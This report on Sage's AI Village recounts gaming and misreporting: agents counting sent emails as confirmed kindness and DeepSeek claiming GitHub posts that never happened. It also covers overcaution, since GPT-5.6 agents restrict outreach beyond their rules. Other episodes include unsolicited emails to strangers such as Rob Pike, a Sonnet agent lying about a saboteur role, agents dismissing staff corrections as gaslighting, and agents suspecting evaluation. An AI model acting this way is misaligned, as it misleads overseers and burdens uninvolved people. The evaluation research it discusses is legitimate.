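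### Kindness by the hundred

On 22 December Binksmith gave the ten agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness during Christmas week, "as many (and as wonderful!)" as they could, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. He also advised the agents to split up and try many things at once.

They had several ideas, including fixing bugs in other people's software, but soon settled on thank-you emails, which were quick to write and easy to count. Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Opus 4.5 sent 11. To verify each act, the agents decided they had to check that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the number in the Sent folder had gone up. These checks showed that an email had been sent, but not whether anyone was glad to get it, which is what Binksmith had asked. According to the AI-written summary, the agents had done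 157 acts by Christmas Day and had received one warm reply to a thank-you email, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

The agents had replaced a goal that was hard to check with one that was easy to check, a common problem in AI research and in workplaces. The instruction to do as many acts as possible within a week was partly to blame. But the agents also ignored a condition in the same instruction that would have stopped the campaign.

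One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Opus 4.5 thanked him for four decades of work and for showing that the best solutions come from removing complexity. Pike posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky with an obscene reply. He accused the people responsible of wrecking the planet and society while having their "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software. He said he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

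The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2025) worked out what had happened and described it in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. He couldn't easily find the email in the Village's replay viewer, but noticed that the page loaded what looked like full transcripts in the background. He saved them and had Claude Code search them for Pike's name and put the events in order. Opus 4.5 had entered the address in one session, the subject line in the next and the message in a third, posting a progress report after each. After sending the email, it reported that "Act #3" was complete and that its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 emails. It had already written that morning to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other creators of programming languages, and was looking for a fourth recipient.

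### Willison's objection and Sage's reply

Willison thought the Village was, on the surface, an interesting test of the models, but he objected to wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He quoted Tekofsky's November post, which had originally said that "luckily" most of the 300 addresses were invented, and argued that the post missed the point. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them email strangers "without any human review". He thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Sage has since removed "luckily" from the post and added that it told the agents to stop.

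Binksmith replied that the agents needed email accounts because Sage wanted to see how they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. The agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, he said, so the team hadn't really considered the problem. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little time, but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than Sage predicted. He said Sage had now told the agents, in their prompt and in the chat, not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so during the poverty goal.

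That last admission matters most because it undercuts the claim that the problem was new. Sage had published its own account of the 300 emails five weeks before Christmas. The reply also doesn't fully answer Willison's objection. Losing a few seconds may be a small inconvenience, but Pike had not agreed to it, and an agent can run a shop without writing to him. An instruction to the agents isn't human review either, and Sage added an approval step only later. Willison did come to accept that some instruction was necessary, since an agent with an internet-connected computer could open a free email account elsewhere if Sage only took away its Gmail.

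Van Rossum had meanwhile answered his email with "Stop". Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, asked Opus 4.5 to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness. On 26 December the agents stopped the emails and began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, but Binksmith ruled those out too. They then wrote a guide to kindness based on consent. The agents followed the new rule readily, but it took complaints and an explicit ban for them to see a problem that most people would have seen at once.

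### What the wider audience heard

Pike's post introduced the Village to many people as a source of junk mail. On the forum Hacker News, a user called suralind compared the email to a pay rise of about 50 cents, which feels like a slap in the face. Others assumed that an AI company was behind it. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and several people had to explain that the email came from a small charity, not Anthropic. One commenter thought Anthropic should forbid customers to use the name in this way. Willison, who had seen people outraged at Anthropic, also called the use of the name a bad design choice.

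One user in the discussion called it unethical to experiment on unwilling participants, and another compared the project to putting a poorly tested self-driving car into traffic. Defenders answered that the email was less harmful than ordinary spam. They also said nobody had meant to thank Pike insincerely, because hardly any human was involved, but some readers thought that made the email worse.

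Press coverage mostly took Pike's side. Tom Hawking's Gizmodo article, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, welcomed the affair as a reminder that the "singularity" was not yet close. He mocked the agents for having raised only $1,984 for charity and said the figure didn't seem to have increased since September. It hadn't increased because the fundraiser had ended in May. Most of the agents that raised the money had since left, so his readers were judging December's models by what earlier ones had done in April. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* called the Village very interesting, then discussed children watching AI-generated videos and the price of computer memory.

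In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo had imagined viewers realising that such agents might one day do almost any job, and finding them adorable but sometimes sneaky. Most people who wrote about the Christmas emails instead treated them as another example of "slop", a common term for worthless AI-generated material, and argued about energy use, jobs and the companies' motives. Few discussed how the agents had substituted sending emails for being kind, or the weeks of false claims that came before, although Willison's post pointed readers to both.

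Some recipients still drew a reasonable conclusion about agents. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar email from Haiku 4.5 and replied publicly in *Thanks AI!*. Most of his letter lists grievances against "AI purveyors", and it never mentions the Village. But he ends by predicting that agents, like the one that emailed him, will flood the remaining channels of human communication and make people suspicious of any message from someone not in the room.

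These reactions came from people angry or interested enough to write, and nobody surveyed the many others who saw Pike's screenshot. In July 2026, *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, still introduced the Village by describing Pike's anger. The post expressed sympathy for him but pointed out that in the 1980s he had helped create Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted computer-generated messages to an online group for single people and fooled many of them.

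## 2026: tighter rules, a repeated fundraiser and outside assessments

Sage had responded to complaints about the Christmas emails with an instruction, which an agent could misread or forget. By June 2026 it also required human approval. An agent that wants to contact somebody, or to post on a website meant for people, must first submit the recipient and the text through a tool called "request outreach approval", and a staff member accepts or refuses. Binksmith writes that the message has to offer the recipient "substantial value", because agents often overestimated how valuable their messages were to people or didn't consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to anyone who writes to them first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

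This largely meets Willison's demand that a person decide whether to take up a stranger's time. It still seems to depend on the agents obeying, because they keep their email accounts, and after a refusal the software only tells them not to go ahead.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes a page about each agent for AI Digest's website, and these pages may contain errors. According to AI Digest, staff refused several of DeepSeek-V3.2's requests to contact open-source software projects, but let it report a bug to a service called SwarmMemo. DeepSeek also decided not to send an email that staff had approved, after noticing that the text overstated a claim.

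GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that joined in July 2026, went much further in this direction. Its goal was to build as many good relationships as possible with agents outside the Village. With staff approval, it posted one polite message to each of six software projects, received no replies and never followed up, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. It then spent months declining invitations and waiting for an explicit request. Sage's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, from late August, notes that the GPT-5.6 models restrict their own outreach more strictly than their prompts require. The approval rule can't directly explain this, since it doesn't cover messages to other AIs. Less than a year earlier, the Village's agents had written to outsiders freely.

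### More agents and longer days

In June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents working four hours a day. Sage usually split them between two chat rooms. The most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in #best, along with the best open-source model. The other agents worked in #rest. This let the strongest models work without distraction from weaker ones. Computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month, compared with $3,700 for the month of the first fundraiser.

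Kozobarich, in the magazine Asterisk, gives a later figure of 27 agents for eight hours a day, which is 27 times as many daily agent-hours as at the launch. Sage also counted 27 agents in late August, plus 11 in a side Village where people could again talk to them. In early December the agents worked from nine to five, Pacific time, and a chart on the website compared 38 of them. Their goal until 11 December was "Maximize your own joy".

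Sage gave 22 agents a different goal each for four months from 6 July. This was closer to Kokotajlo's original plan, though Sage still chose the goals. One agent had to maximise views on its YouTube channel, another the profits of a merchandise shop, and Claude Opus 4.8 had to help all the others succeed.

### The same goal, a quarter of the money

Around the project's first anniversary, Sage repeated the charity fundraiser with the latest models, running them for about as many hours as in 2025. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and built several websites, a trivia quiz and a promotional video. They raised $510, compared with $1,984 the year before, though *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes them as far more capable than their predecessors.

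Most of the money raised in 2025 had come from people watching the Village. In 2026 viewers could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and fewer people were excited enough to follow along. By April 2026 many people were also using agents at work, so an AI asking for donations was less of a curiosity than it had been a year earlier.

In early April, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign had raised $115 from three supporters. With so few donors, one generous viewer could have changed the result substantially.

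Sage's rules also limited the agents, who could no longer write to strangers without approval. They were reluctant to open social media accounts, Kozobarich reports, and worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians" and put more work into proving that the donation link was genuine than into finding people to click on it. GPT-5.4 did try Twitter but gained barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds in 2025.

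The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which Tekofsky alluded to in her post's subtitle, "It helps if your donors are human". They had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village and continued to do so during the fundraiser. Opus joined ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, and at some point had written 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

Some of this was bad judgement, since a good fundraiser would have noticed that its audience had no money. But Sage's rules, the smaller audience and the lost novelty would have hurt a good fundraiser too, and the total doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The drop of about 75% in a year therefore doesn't mean that AI became that much worse at raising money.

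By contrast, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on a set of controlled persuasion studies in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.1, which had worked in the Village in 2025, was among the strongest persuaders. The AI in those studies already had people to persuade, whereas the Village's agents had to find people first, a different skill that they were partly forbidden to use.

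A fair comparison would run old and new models several times, simultaneously, under the same rules and with similar audiences. A single continuous Village can't do that. Tekofsky acknowledges this limit and compares the project to anthropology in a real village. She adds that nobody can repeat the conditions of 2025, because the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

### What one Village can establish

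The fundraiser is an extreme case of a general problem. In the review of 2025, Tekofsky lists several reasons for caution, beginning with the fact that the Village runs only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memory. Because the agents choose what to remember, they partly shape their own personalities, as she explains in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. They also mislead one another, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. And the Village tests them on clicking through ordinary programs, so an agent that could easily send an email through a direct software connection might fail in Gmail.

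Sage has tested two of these explanations informally. It has given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. This suggests that the other agents added little or hindered the work as much as they helped, though Tekofsky gives no scores. Sage also compared two copies of Opus 4.5 on different scaffolds and found no major difference. But both copies worked in the same Village, so this comparison can't show whether the other agents were holding them back.

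Another difficulty is that agents increasingly suspect they are being tested. By late 2025, they often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the date as "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". A model that believes this may behave better than it otherwise would, or take the consequences less seriously.

Because of these limits, the Village is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they can't. An agent that builds a working website without help shows that its model can build one, but a failure could come from the model, an old note in the agent's memory, another agent's mistake or a badly placed button.

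### The case for tests like this

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of work in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Tekofsky is one of the paper's 18 authors, so the paper isn't an independent endorsement of the Village. They use "open-world evaluations" to mean a small number of long, messy, real-world tasks, which researchers judge mainly by reading closely what the agent did. They argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate a model's ability. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. An agent may also fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA or a usage limit unrelated to the skill being tested.

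For their own first test, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it forgot where to find its login details. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded a success, but the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, much as o3 had invented details in the Village.

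The paper surveys similar projects. Two of the best known are Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a Claude model plays a children's video game, and Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop. Kapoor and colleagues describe them alongside the Village as follows:

| Project | Length | Human role | Cost | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
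| AI Village | Months | Set-up only | About $50,000 a year | Built word games, launched a Substack, kept working for weeks | Persistent hallucination, unproductive loops, trouble with on-screen controls |
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Weeks | Set-up only | Not disclosed | Battled trainers, advanced the story | Stuck in one cave for about 80 hours |
| Project Vend | Weeks | Monitoring | Not disclosed | Made a weekly profit in its second phase | People talked it into giving away stock |

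"Set-up only" understates how much viewers and staff helped the Village in its first months. The other two projects also have advantages the Village lacks. The Pokémon game stays the same, so a newer model can be tested in the cave where an older one got stuck, and the shop's performance can be measured by its profit. The Village offers more variety and puts models from rival developers together.

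The paper acknowledges several weaknesses of such tests. Other researchers can't reproduce them exactly, and judging the results takes expertise and a lot of time. Even careful readers of the logs will miss things. When people help, it is hard to say who deserves the credit, and one success is weak evidence of how reliably an agent would succeed again. Because the internet keeps changing, results from the same test a year apart aren't comparable, as was the case with the fundraiser. The paper also warns that chance variation between runs can be larger than the differences between agents, so these tests can't cleanly rank models. That weakens Tekofsky's finding that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025. They may well have been the best, but most of those results rest on one run each.

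The authors mainly want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, so they let people clear incidental obstacles. Sage, by contrast, has generally left the agents alone since August 2025 to see how they behave. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes the Village a poor guide to the upper limit, because an agent that spends a week on a problem a person could have fixed in a minute might have done impressive work with the rest of the week.

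Against the paper's six recommendations, the Village does best on openness. Sage has released its logs, its staff's messages are visible in the chat, and it gives a rough monthly cost. It does worse on the first recommendation, which is to state in advance what ability a test measures and what would follow from success. It is hard to say which ability "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" tests, though it makes a good story. The paper also recommends a dry run, and Sage did run a test village before the launch. But agents with permanent memories would remember the rehearsal, so Sage would need separate copies for each new goal. The remaining recommendation is to monitor agents while they work, and the paper cites the Village's hundreds of unsolicited emails as a reason. Sage's approval tool catches bad messages to people before they go out, but not false claims that agents make to one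 another.

### How groups of agents go wrong

Those internal falsehoods concern Kozobarich most. The Asterisk article argues that more capable models may work better individually without working better together, because many of the Village's failures come from the group.

In one game, the agents built a role-playing game together. Each day they secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Another agent produced the time-stamped record, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents began to doubt the record, and the one that had first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. DeepSeek wrongly claimed that the untidy spacing in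 GPT-5's code hid a message about eggs, and the agents voted GPT-5 out.

Working in groups also made the agents' plans grow out of control. When Sage gave the agents a way to ask people for help with physical tasks, they first proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added to the plan time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the one before, and the agents kept praising one another's ideas.

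A more worrying problem is that staff couldn't always correct a belief the agents shared. The agents once invented a document, searched for it for a day, and treated people's assurances that it didn't exist as gaslighting. One agent later wrote a history that presented this as the moment they learned to trust their "collective experience over official pronouncements". During the egg game, the agents voted out the Claude Code copy of Opus after a technical fault. A staff member explained that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had lied about the fault.

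Kozobarich strengthens the argument by comparing these incidents with experiments elsewhere, which suggest that the problems were not just due to the Village's particular mix of agents. Researchers studying a "Mandela effect" in AI agents had other agents argue for false claims about checkable facts, and the test agents later adopted the claims as memories. The political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

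But in the later Village, groups of agents also sometimes corrected errors. In 2026 DeepSeek reported that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub and that a maintainer had replied. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted, and DeepSeek cut the score it had given itself from 98 to about 30, according to AI Digest. No agent had done this for the invented mailing list in 2025. More capable models may therefore fix more of the group's problems than Kozobarich expects, at least when one of them checks.

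The released transcripts should help settle this, and Sage has suggested that researchers measure how cooperation changes over time and which agents exaggerate their success the most. In late November, Sage was using AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page to advertise grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for such work. The page also lists a guest study that treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a natural case of "compounding misalignment".

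Sage has also argued that the Village could have warned people about an incident at OpenAI in which agents in a research cluster organised themselves into teams and drifted from their assigned tasks. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* matches many details of the incident to things the Village's agents had done, but acknowledges selecting them in hindsight. A prediction written beforehand would be much better evidence. The match is also poor on an important point, the effect of impossible tasks. Sage says these helped to drive the misconduct at OpenAI, where most or all of the agents involved had them, but the Village's agents had not turned to desperate strategies when given goals they couldn't achieve.

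### Who has been watching

AI Digest says its readers include people at Oxford University, the US Department of Energy, OpenAI and DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry. This shows that it reaches some of the professionals it wanted as readers, but AI Digest gives no numbers and doesn't say whether they follow the Village or the site's other explainers.

The Village's influence on researchers and writers is easier to trace. Kapoor and colleagues cite it, and Asterisk published Kozobarich's account. In February 2026 an outside blogger had what felt like the beginnings of a research collaboration with Opus 4.5, and cross-posted *A call for experiments in LLM villages* (2026) from the agent's Substack. (The "Agent Village" in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is a separate experiment, which gave AI agents to people at a month-long gathering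 in California.)

None of this measures whether the Village gives people a more accurate picture of AI. Sage could test that fairly cheaply. It could show some people a Village post and others a chart of benchmark scores, ask both groups to predict how current agents would do on new tasks, and compare their predictions with the results. Asking both groups again a few months later would also be worthwhile, because what people learn about agents goes out of date quickly.

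In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which set a new standard for operating computers and browsers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then, the best models were much better at this than the agents that missed buttons in 2025. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. Claude Fable 5, a strong Anthropic model from June 2026, was good at checking its work before announcing it but worse at checking whether the work served its goal, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*.

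Sage rarely retires old models, so their faults persist. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that in November 2026, 19 months after the model joined, it was still blaming its tools before checking them. Twice it misread a list and wrongly concluded that all its code had vanished. It also kept approving changes to a shared project without being asked to review them, and GPT-6 Astra had to tell it several times to stop.
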